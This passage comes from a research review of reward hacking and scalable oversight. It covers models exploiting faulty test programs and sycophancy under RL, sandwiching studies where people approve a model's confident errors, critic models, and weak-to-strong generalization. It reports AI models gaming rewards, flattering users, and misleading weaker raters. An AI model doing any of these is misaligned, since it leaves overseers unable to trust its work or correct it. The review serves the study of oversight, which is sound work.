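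The rollback provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because OpenAI was updating an existing model. It is good evidence that what goes into the reward can matter more than size. Adding a signal that came directly from satisfied users apparently helped shift a widely used model within one update. The behaviour was detected quickly because it was obvious to many users, whereas well-written wrong answers about subjects they didn't understand would not be.

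### Whether honesty paid as well as exploiting the flaw

One explanation for the conflicting size trends is that more capable models gain less from cheating. Suppose an exploit always earns a reward of 1, and honest attempts earn 1 when they succeed and 0 when they fail. The exploit then earns 0.7 more on average than an honest attempt if honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, but only 0.05 more if they succeed 95% of the time, which makes the incentive to exploit 14 times smaller.

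This fits the coding results reasonably well. Strong agents in *SpecBench* could often build what the task required, which also passed the visible tests. The contest problems that Beigi and colleagues used were much harder for their models. Even at its best, the 14-billion-parameter model passed the complete tests only about half the time, so exploits could still raise its reward substantially. A much stronger model might have solved most of the problems and gained little from hacking, but nobody has shown this on the same task.

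This explanation requires honest success to earn the full reward, which it did not always do. The crudest reward in the image study favoured refusals however well the model could answer. Consistent with this, training made most of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses worse under that reward, but only 26.4% worse under the reward that credited correct answers. Hacking still fell with size under the crudest reward, and honest ability does not explain why. Ability also doesn't help with sycophancy, since a model that can do the sum gains nothing by contradicting a user who dislikes the answer.

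Greater ability can't fully remove the incentive to exploit a flawed reward, because human raters sometimes reject correct answers. If raters reject 10% of a model's correct answers, even a model that is always correct could raise its approval rate from 90% to 100% by switching to answers that raters always approve. If raters reject more correct answers as those answers become harder to follow, this incentive grows with the capability gap between model and rater. The encouraging results for larger models therefore apply best to tasks where good solutions earn high rewards, however advanced they are.

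### How easily models found the flaw

The flaws also took very different amounts of skill to exploit. Any model can refuse a question, so even the smallest image model could exploit a reward for refusing. Exploiting the faulty test program took some knowledge of how such programs work, which a model with 1.5 billion parameters may rarely have shown. Training can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears in a policy's answers. Larger models try a wider range of workable strategies, so their advantage should be greatest when a flaw is hard to find.

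Another experiment by Beigi and colleagues suggests that finding the flaw took up much of the training. They switched the 14-billion-parameter model to the complete tests after it had begun to hack, and its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. When they restored the faulty tests, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Training on the complete tests had suppressed the exploit, but the model could still describe it.

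Closing two of the three loopholes didn't solve the problem either. The model switched to the remaining one, which accounted for 85% to 91% of its hacks. Within 60 steps, it exploited that loophole in 49% to 61% of its answers, depending on which one was left.

Models can easily find sycophancy because people flatter one another in the text that models learn from. This may be why Perez and colleagues saw it before any preference training. A strategy that depended on knowing exactly what a particular group of experts overlooks would be much rarer, and small models might not find it at all. Experiments that use rewards with obvious flaws may therefore make larger models look better than they are, because every model can find the flaw but only the larger ones can do the task well.

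### Thresholds and smooth trends

An abrupt change in behaviour does not require an abrupt change in ability. In the simplest models of selection, each training step multiplies the odds of a rewarded behaviour by a constant factor. If p is the share of answers that show the behaviour, p₀ is its starting value and s is its advantage per step, then after t steps

log(p / (1 − p)) = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + s × t

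The table uses an invented advantage of s = 0.05 and three starting shares, which could belong to a small, a medium and a large model.

| Starting share | Share after 200 steps | Step at which the share reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2% | 322 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 138 |

The starting share rises by a factor of 100 each time, but the results after 200 steps make it look as if there is a threshold. Training the small model for another 122 steps would remove much of the apparent difference. The change may be even more abrupt in actual training, because each sampled answer shifts the policy towards producing that answer in proportion to its reward advantage, so a rare behaviour is reinforced very little until it becomes more common.

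Something like this could explain the difference between the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter models on the contest problems, because Beigi and colleagues gave all their models the same amount of training. But they describe the smallest model as having converged, which suggests it didn't just need more training. Runs of different lengths at each size would help settle this. The o3 results can't, because four checkpoints are too few to distinguish a steady rise from a sudden one.

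The definition of hacking can also make it look more sudden than it is. In the 14-billion-parameter run, performance on the complete tests began to fall around step 100, about 60 steps before hacking became common by the strict definition. In between, many programs passed the faulty tests but only some of the complete ones. These counted as partly honest, although they were already a sign that the two rewards were separating.

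The model's answers to questions about flawed programs also gave early warning of hacking. At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the faulty tests but failed the complete ones. They asked whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass without being correct. The share of programs for which the model answered all three questions clearly rose above 35% about 40 training steps before sustained hacking began. Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but scored high on these questions averaged a 37% hack rate 20 steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that hacked 15% to 30% of the time but scored low.

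Selection models could also allow forecasts before the behaviour becomes common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predictions based on how common a behaviour was, and how much advantage it had under the reward, before reinforcement learning began. After the developers fitted one constant to a single run, their predicted gains for each part of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

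The main difficulty is measuring the starting share of a rare behaviour. To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 behaviour at least once, researchers would have to examine about 300,000 answers. This is feasible when a complete test program can identify the exploits automatically. Using human raters would be extremely expensive, and it would be impossible if they could not recognise the exploit.

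## Sandwiching: raters weaker than the model, with a better standard to check them

To measure how often people approve a model's mistakes, researchers need raters who can't recognise the mistakes and somebody else who can. Sandwiching provides both by using a task on which the model outperforms one group of people but not another. The less able group tries to get reliable answers from the model, and the more able group marks the results. This design is a common test of scalable oversight, meaning methods that help a weaker rater judge a stronger model correctly. The models in these experiments have usually been only slightly better at the task than the less able group.

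### How the experiment works

Cotra (2021) proposed the design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, when GPT-3 was a leading language model. GPT-3 was trained on more text about illness than most people who answer health questions online have read, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. Cotra wanted researchers to practise drawing out such knowledge using raters who lacked it. For example, people who can't program might train a model to write code, or people who barely know French might train one to translate it. Researchers would also train a version of the model with feedback from experts, then check whether the non-experts' version was as good.

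The non-experts may use any help except the experts'. They can split a problem into parts, have other models explain technical terms, or ask the model to justify its answers. In the LessWrong comments on the post, Cotra endorsed a commenter's stricter version of the rule, under which no data from experts may be used in training. Otherwise the experiment would rely on knowledge that nobody will have once models surpass the experts.

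*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and only then do the experts evaluate it. In the outer loop, researchers use the experts' verdict to improve the method and try again. With a superhuman model there would be no outer loop, so the goal is a method that works the first time. Here the non-experts' conviction represents rater approval, and the experts' verdict represents correctness.

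Another commenter doubted that a good method would be easy to find. A business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract knows its purpose but not the law, and the lawyer has the opposite problem. People have dealt with this for centuries, yet the commenter still expected that an owner who was also a legal expert would get a much better contract.

### Where the imitation fails

The non-experts are in a realistic position, since they have a capable model that they can't fully trust and no sure way to tell whether they have judged it correctly. The model's situation is less realistic, because the experts who know more than it does have usually written down much of what they know, and the model has read it. For example, a model may give good medical advice because doctors agree on that advice in thousands of documents, in which case the raters only have to get it to repeat the consensus.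 No such documents would exist for a superhuman model's best answers.

The model must also be less capable than the experts, so sandwiching cannot test a gap between the model and the raters that is larger than the gap between a specialist and a novice.

Researchers can create less able raters cheaply by giving competent people too little time. But a rater who lacks time isn't limited in the same way as one who lacks knowledge. If a model quotes a sentence from a long story, a hurried rater can look it up and understand it, whereas someone who knows no law may not understand a legal citation even after finding it.

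### People questioning an unreliable assistant

Nobody had yet tried Cotra's proposal when Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of it at Anthropic. They replaced the experts with answer keys and did not train the model further. People talked to the model and then answered four-option multiple-choice questions.

Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. The others came from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. Its stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five. The model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful, could see the whole story.

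The data-labelling company Surge AI supplied ten people, five for each task. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. In each group, one person working alone did far better than the others and better than the model, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues excluded both because they were at least as able as the model. The exclusion is reasonable, but it makes cases where the model's help was useless harder to see.

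| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people's combined answers | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people's combined answers, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model with the best prompting method, and much higher than people alone. They learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic, to ask for quotations they could look up, and to restart the conversation to check whether its answers were consistent.

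The capability gap was very small, though. On MMLU, the model was exactly as accurate as one person alone when asked directly, and with its best prompting method it only matched four people's combined answers. That half of the experiment was closer to a collaboration between equals than to oversight of a stronger model. Leading models have since reached roughly the estimated expert score on MMLU, so experts no longer outperform them enough for the same questions to be used this way.

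Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after each question to help them learn which strategies worked. They acknowledge that this removes one of the main difficulties, knowing when a method is reliable enough to use. Scores improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so the feedback probably did not teach participants much.

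### Confidently wrong

Talking with the model raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. On QuALITY, their new confidence roughly matched their accuracy. On MMLU, they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident by about 5 points.

The combined answers reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions and 89 of the 100 QuALITY questions. About 16 of those MMLU answers (19%) and about 11 of those QuALITY answers (12%) were wrong. The combined answers contained 22 errors on MMLU and 14 on QuALITY, so roughly three-quarters of the errors came with maximum confidence, and someone who reviewed only the answers with lower confidence would have missed them.

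Three people who are each 80% sure of the same answer are enough to reach this level of confidence if the fourth has no preference, because the formula multiplies the four people's probabilities as if they had judged independently. But all four had consulted the same model, and a false claim that convinced one of them could easily convince the others. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept confident, plausible falsehoods that they didn't know enough to check.

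### Knowing the answer or catching the error

People can improve on a model's answers without being able to judge them. Suppose someone knows a share k of the answers for certain, gives those, and accepts whatever the model answers to the rest. If the model is right with probability m on every question, the person's accuracy is

k + (1 − k)m

which exceeds the model's accuracy by k(1 − m).

One person working alone scored 57.2% on MMLU. If they knew some answers and guessed among four options on the rest, the share they knew, k, was about 0.43. With m = 0.572, the formula predicts 75.6% for a person with the model, and the actual score was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because people aren't certain of everything they know and the model was probably weaker on questions that people found hard. Still, a person could get the MMLU result without any skill at catching errors. On QuALITY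 the formula predicts 72%, nearly 5 points too low, so looking up quotations may have helped.

This strategy becomes less useful as models improve. If k stays at 0.43 while the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the person's contribution falls from 18 points to 2.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspected the same strategy when they reanalysed the data. On MMLU, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. A second dataset from the original team showed a larger difference, and QuALITY showed none. If the benefit came from cross-examining the model, people who had longer conversations should have been right more often. But people probably talked longer about harder questions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

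Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which the strategy would be of little use. They wrote or adapted questions on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, each with two possible answers. They recruited 192 people online to answer four questions each, and let them talk to GPT-3.5. The participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Each received three questions that the model had answered correctly when the researchers tested it earlier, and one that it had not.

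Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying them.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the false positive rate. Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, so they failed to correct about 62% of its errors. Their overall accuracy implies that they correctly answered about 82% of the questions that it got right. If undecided participants are counted as choosing the wrong answer, approval would be about 77%, only 2 points above the model's correctness. The gap was close to zero, even though participants approved most of the model's errors, because they also rejected many of its correct answers.

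In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had argued for the right answer this time, so there was no error to catch. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions is a sensible method, but it misses errors the model makes consistently, as it does with chess engines.

Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it, much like a one-round debate. Reading the arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. It did seem to help when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

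### More research, more confidence

Participants in the first study had about seven minutes per question and could not look anything up, so Recchia and colleagues ran a second study with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written.

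Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. This may be because the list was poor. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help a non-expert.

More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. The same thing happened in a later wave, in which participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer to a legal question can contain many true statements, and someone who confirms several of them may trust the conclusion more without having checked the step that is wrong.

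Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have pulled both good and bad researchers towards the model's 75%. But there were only ten people in this group, and they were not randomly assigned, so this is only a hypothesis worth testing.

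If that is right, it matters when raters see the model's answer. A rater who works on the question first has an independent opinion to compare with the model's. But ordinary preference training starts by showing raters the model's responses, and a rater who can't answer the question couldn't form a useful opinion beforehand anyway.

### Help from a model that looks for flaws

A model can also help a rater by criticising the answer instead of defending it. The rater then only has to decide whether a specific complaint is right, which is often easier than finding the problem.

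Saunders and colleagues also tested this on summaries with known flaws. They asked people to write summaries containing a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and to record what it was. Other people found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see eight criticisms by a model, so even with help they missed more than half. The summaries' authors considered 73% of the criticisms people made without help valid, and 71% of those made with help, so the improvement did not come from accepting every criticism the model offered.

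Saunders and colleagues also compared their five models as critics of their own summaries. As the models got stronger, their ability to write useful criticisms improved faster than the flaws in their summaries became harder to criticise. If this trend continued, a model's help could keep up with the growing difficulty of judging its work. The researchers say they have no strong reason to think the trend would continue, and they don't know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning.

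Raters benefit only from the flaws that a model points out, which may be fewer than it can detect. To measure the difference, the researchers had each model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether a summary contained a flaw. The second used the model's written criticisms, which people rated for validity and severity. If the first method selects better summaries, the model has information that its criticisms don't convey.

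The estimate picked better summaries than the criticisms did. Larger models were better at both detecting and explaining flaws, but the estimate's advantage stayed about the same. Results on four artificial tasks were mixed, with the estimate working better on logic puzzles and criticisms working better on addition and reading comprehension. The estimate may rely on clues such as writing style, which can suggest that a summary is probably flawed without identifying a flaw to report. The comparison on summaries used human judgments as the standard, so it would not reveal flaws that people consistently miss.

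McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to programming with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that they trained with RLHF to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed the altered programs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically took 50 minutes. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the reviewers' shorter comments, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

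CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it reported fewer nonexistent problems than it did alone. Compared with unaided contractors, they reported more nonexistent problems but wrote more thorough reviews.

A further test used ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem and another person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, the reviewer found a serious flaw 24% of the time. Without criticisms, a second rater gave answers that had been called flawless an equally poor rating only 6% of the time. The two rates are not fully comparable, because CriticGPT had selected the suspicious answers, and a persuasive but mistaken criticism could have lowered some ratings. Still, the result suggests that ordinary raters were approving a fair number of flawed answers.

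Larger critics missed fewer bugs. McAleese and colleagues estimate that an untrained critic would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match one trained with their method. The programs under review stayed the same as the critics got stronger, so this trend can't show what happens when the programs' author improves too.

The real test would be to train a new policy on the assisted ratings, and neither team did this. McAleese and colleagues note that critics may remove some human biases but add consistent errors of their own, which training could then exploit.

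Raters can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Most experiments count this as a success, but the success may not carry over to harder questions. *FindTheFlaws* can be used to check raters' reasons, because experts have marked where the reasoning in its flawed solutions goes wrong. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. On some of the tasks, though not on the medical answers described earlier, experts find flaws better than the best models tested, so those tasks can be used for sandwiching.

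### Standards beyond the best experts

When no expert outperforms the model, expert judgment can't serve as the standard. Cotra suggests comparing models trained by laypeople with models trained by experts, where both groups have the best available tools. If the tools make expertise unnecessary, the two sets of models should be similar. That similarity wouldn't prove that either group was right, however, since the same convincing error could fool both.

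Cotra also suggests waiting for the outcome. Researchers could judge a stock-picking model's advice a year later, when they know which prices rose, and compare that judgment with the raters' original one. She recommends this for research but not as a permanent solution, because she expects that very capable systems could eventually tamper with the instruments that measure outcomes.

Games provide a standard much sooner. Cotra excluded Go from her proposal because a program can learn it from wins and losses, without human approval. That is a good reason not to use Go to practise training with human feedback, but having a standard independent of human approval makes such games more useful for measuring approval. Strong players could judge a program's moves, and an even stronger program could check their judgments. The stronger program would make mistakes, but probably far fewer than the players.

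In the existing work with chess, Fluri and colleagues ran consistency checks without human raters. Contradictions were rare in ordinary positions, but a search designed to find them turned up many more. Using the same approach, the researchers also found clear contradictions in forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in models that predict human rights violations and bail decisions.

*Deception Chess* describes a game, organised by users of the forum LessWrong, that comes closer to testing human judgment. One player faced the chess program Komodo 12 with three advisers, one honest and two deceptive, whose roles were assigned at random and in private. The player had to work out whose advice to follow, much as a rater has to decide whether to trust a more capable model. But all the advisers were human, and one game isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

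Neither the consistency checks nor the chess game measured human approval at several levels of model strength. Chess would suit such a study well, because researchers can set engines to different strengths and have a stronger engine grade every piece of advice.

Formal proof could provide an even better standard. A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language, so a theorem can pass even if hardly anyone understands the argument. Mathematicians could grade ordinary written proofs from models of different strengths, and researchers could compare the grades with the results of formal checking. A failed check would be hard to interpret because the error might be in the translation into the formal language rather than in the original proof. A person also has to judge whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

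### One capability gap at a time

A sandwiching experiment measures how well particular people judge a particular model with a particular kind of help. It covers only one capability gap, so it can't show how errors change as the gap grows.

When Bowman and colleagues asked the model directly, it did no better than people alone on MMLU and 11 points better on QuALITY, and people with the model beat the model alone by about 18 points on both. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the model led people alone by 20 points, and people with its help did 4 points worse than the model. These results could mean that the advantage of people with a model over the model alone disappears as the model's lead over people widens. But the studies also used different questions, models, participants and numbers of options, and any of these could explain the change.

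A broader comparison, cited by Recchia and colleagues, points in the same direction. Vaccaro and others (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that when people were better than the AI, the two together usually outperformed either alone. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. Most of these experiments were not about training or oversight, and the comparison is between studies, so it suggests the direction of the effect but not its rate.

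Cotra was more optimistic about going beyond the experts. If similar tools worked in several domains and for raters at several levels of ability, she saw no particular reason why they would stop working when a model went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. This is plausible. The experts take no part in the oversight, so the raters' task doesn't suddenly change when the model passes the experts. But the argument covers only a small step, and success at several capability gaps is a demanding condition. Cotra also wanted evidence that oversight would not take much more work if models became 10 or 100 times larger.

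A failure is somewhat easier to extrapolate than a success. If people can't catch the errors of a model only slightly more capable than they are, the same people with the same help probably won't do better with a much stronger model. But the help may also improve, since stronger models in the summary study wrote better criticisms.

None of these studies measured how often the same people approved known wrong answers from models of several strengths. Such a study would be cheaper with ordinary raters than with experts. Recchia and colleagues paid participants in their first experiment about £18 each, roughly £3,500 in total, and the experiment's 192 wrong answers give a margin of error of about 7 points on the false positive rate. Repeating this with five models would cost about £17,500 in participant payments.

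## Weak-to-strong generalization: strong models trained on weak labels

Researchers can replace the human rater with a small model at very little cost, then widen the capability gap by training larger and larger models on its labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The large models nearly always became more accurate than the small models that had labelled their training data, but they gained least on the task most like preference training.

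### A small model as the rater

Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task and had it label new questions, which it sometimes got wrong. They then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels. To find out how well the large model could do with perfect labels, they fine-tuned another copy of it on correct answers and called that copy's accuracy the ceiling. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest.

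They report the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 10 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling model despite the bad labels would score 1.

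Burns and colleagues hoped for more than 0 because a large model that can write complicated code can probably already judge, to some degree, whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor only has to show which of the model's existing abilities are relevant, without teaching it new ones.

The supervisor labels the questions in advance and never reads the student's answers, so the student has no chance to persuade it. Burns and colleagues also left out the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. Their experiment shows how far a student copies its supervisor's existing mistakes, but it can't show whether training would teach the student new ways to mislead the supervisor, as it did in the human study of reading and programming.

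### Results on three tasks

The language benchmarks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. In the chess task, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of several ChatGPT responses a person had preferred.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even across very large gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
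| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% across small gaps | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low |

Reward modelling matters most here because it is a step of RLHF. With a PGR of 10%, the student in the example above would reach only 62%. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without new techniques.

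However, the "correct" labels in this task were people's preferences, so the task has the same limitation as the gold reward in the overoptimization experiments. Even a student with a PGR of 1 would only have learned to predict human approval, including approval of wrong answers.

Burns and colleagues list the poor result on this task as an open question. One clue is that an extra round of fine-tuning on the text of the conversations, without preference labels, raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 points. This may have helped the student pick out the qualities that people look for. But some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may also have gained some of their ability from the text. When the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, which they could identify only with the correct labels, the PGR reached 30% to 40%.

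Some later reward models have much higher PGRs, but the gaps between supervisor and ceiling were tiny. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on labels from a 1-billion-parameter one and got PGRs between 32% and 146% on six preference datasets. On one dataset, a PGR of 99% corresponded to a gain of only 3.1 points in accuracy. With Qwen models the PGR ranged from −89% to about 1,000%, and the highest came from a gain of 0.82 points where the supervisor and the ceiling differed by less than a tenth of a point. The ratio means very little when its denominator is that small, so these results don't overturn the 10% that Burns and colleagues found across much larger differences in compute.

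### Recovery as the gap grows

These experiments provide some of the few available curves showing how results change across a capability gap, although the horizontal axis is compute rather than ability at the task. Larger students had a higher PGR on the language benchmarks, but on chess puzzles a larger student with the same supervisor had a lower PGR.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports two opposing effects in models trained on preferences. A 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a supervisor of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but larger students made better use of weak labels.

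Even with a constant PGR, the student would fall further short in absolute terms, because it would lose the same fraction of a growing gap. Burns and colleagues give exact figures for an experiment in which AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervised two much better vision models.

| Student | Supervisor | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% | 3.0 |
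| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% | 10.7 |

The stronger student was more accurate, but it fell further short of what it could have done. To lose only 3 points, it would have needed a PGR of about 84%. Two students with different designs are too few to establish a trend, but on any task, keeping the loss constant requires a higher PGR as the gap grows.

Raters might avoid some errors by labelling only the questions they can handle. Burns and colleagues simulated this by training models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on the average puzzle, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

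### Letting the student disagree

Two methods improved on plain fine-tuning, each mainly on one task. The first, an auxiliary confidence loss, rewards the student for trusting its own judgement. In effect, it replaces each weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict

Suppose the supervisor assigns a statement a 30% chance of being true, the student predicts that it is true, and α is 0.75. The student's prediction counts as 1, so the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. The student therefore learns to classify the statement as true, although its supervisor would have classified it as false. The weight α starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training so that the student has time to learn what the task is.

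This loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning with small students, whose own verdicts were less reliable. The method also sets the student's cut-off so that half its verdicts are "yes", which suits balanced yes-or-no questions but not open-ended answers. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, independently tested several methods and found possible signs of consistent improvement only from a version of this loss.

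The second method, bootstrapping, replaces one large step with several small ones. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next. People might likewise supervise a slightly superhuman model and have it supervise a stronger one. Bootstrapping with two intermediate models clearly improved chess results, especially for the largest students, but it helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all in reward modelling. This makes sense because several short steps are better than one long step only if the PGR falls as the gap between supervisor and student grows, and among the three tasks that happened only in chess.

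### What the supervisor would approve

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and the supervisor gave the same answer. On yes-or-no questions, this agreement rate is the approval rate the student would get if the supervisor marked its answers, so it can be compared directly with correctness. The two students below are invented, and their supervisor is right on 60% of questions.

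| Invented student | Supervisor's errors copied | New errors | Correct | Approved | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 24% | 6% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Confidence loss | 15% | 7% | 78% | 68% | 68% |

The first two columns of figures are shares of all questions. The supervisor approves every error it shares with the student and rejects errors that only the student makes. In the first row, it therefore approves the student's answers to the 24% of questions that both get wrong and the 54% that both get right.

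A developer who compared the two invented students by approval would keep the worse one. The real results resembled both rows. After plain fine-tuning, agreement was often well above the supervisor's accuracy, which means the student had copied some of the supervisor's errors. In a few of the most successful runs with the confidence loss, agreement fell below the student's accuracy.

Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, even though they had more capacity to learn those errors and training rewarded copying them. If people's errors were equally hard to copy, the false positive rate might well fall as models improved, but whether they are depends on the kind of errors people make.

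### Random and systematic errors

Suppose raters judge 70% of answers correctly and their errors are random, so each label has a 30% chance of being wrong. A student that sees 11 labelled examples of the same kind of question and follows the majority will be right 92% of the time on that kind of question. With 101 examples, it will almost never be wrong.

Now suppose the raters are always wrong on the same 30% of questions, for instance because they believe any answer that cites statistics. Every label for such a question is wrong, whether there are 11 or 101, so more data only makes the student more certain of the wrong answer.

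| Raters' errors (30% in total) | Student's accuracy with plenty of data | PGR if the ceiling is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 100% | 1 |
| 10 points random, 20 systematic | 80% | 0.33 |
| All systematic | 70% | 0 |

In the middle row, the raters are always wrong on 20% of questions and wrong 12.5% of the time on the rest. In this simple case, the PGR is the share of errors that are random. All three groups of raters are equally accurate, so their accuracy alone can't predict how well the student will do.

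Burns and colleagues found the same contrast on science questions. When they made the supervisor's errors easy for the student to reproduce, the student barely improved on its supervisor, but when they flipped the same number of correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another test, they put all the errors on the longest questions, and students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a weak model's natural errors.

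Unlike the student in the table, a real student starts with its own knowledge, and it can resist a systematic error that is hard to learn or conflicts with that knowledge. Researchers disagree about how systematic human errors are, but invented evidence misled many of the raters in the reading study, which looks more like a systematic error than a random one.

### Why the results may be too optimistic

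Burns and colleagues point out two important differences between their experiment and people supervising superhuman models. First, human errors may be much easier for future models to imitate, because those models will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. The student models in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes.

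To see how much this could matter, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to the end of every question. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it. This is an extreme case, since a model would seldom be shown its rater's verdict, but a model that could predict the verdict accurately would be in a similar position.

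The second difference, which also applies to sandwiching experiments, is that the students' pre-training text already contained human knowledge about many of the tasks. A superhuman model's most advanced knowledge might be harder to draw out. The image experiment partly addresses this. Its vision models had not been trained on labelled images before AlexNet supervised them, and they still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. But people can classify these images easily, so this experiment didn't test superhuman knowledge either.

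The researchers suggest checking the analogy by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models. Children's errors would at least be human ones.

### When theory predicts recovery

Recent theory mostly supports the distinction between random and systematic errors. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) divides a supervisor's error into variance, which would change if the supervisor learned from a different sample of data, and bias, which would not. When variance dominates, a suitable student can always improve on its supervisor, but reducing bias requires further conditions.

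The student can improve greatly on its supervisor in some settings. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple two-layer networks and finds conditions in which the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's. Cutting the supervisor's error by a factor of 10 would then cut the student's by a factor of 100. Under other conditions, the student doesn't improve on its supervisor at all.

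Pre-training also matters a great deal. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pre-training of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints did not outperform their supervisors but later ones did, and the change was fairly abrupt. In their mathematical model, the student improves at first and then reaches a limit set by the supervisor's bias. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a compatible result for reward models. They prove that weak labels can help a student pick out a feature it partly knows from pre-training, but they do not guarantee that the student's error will fall below the supervisor's.

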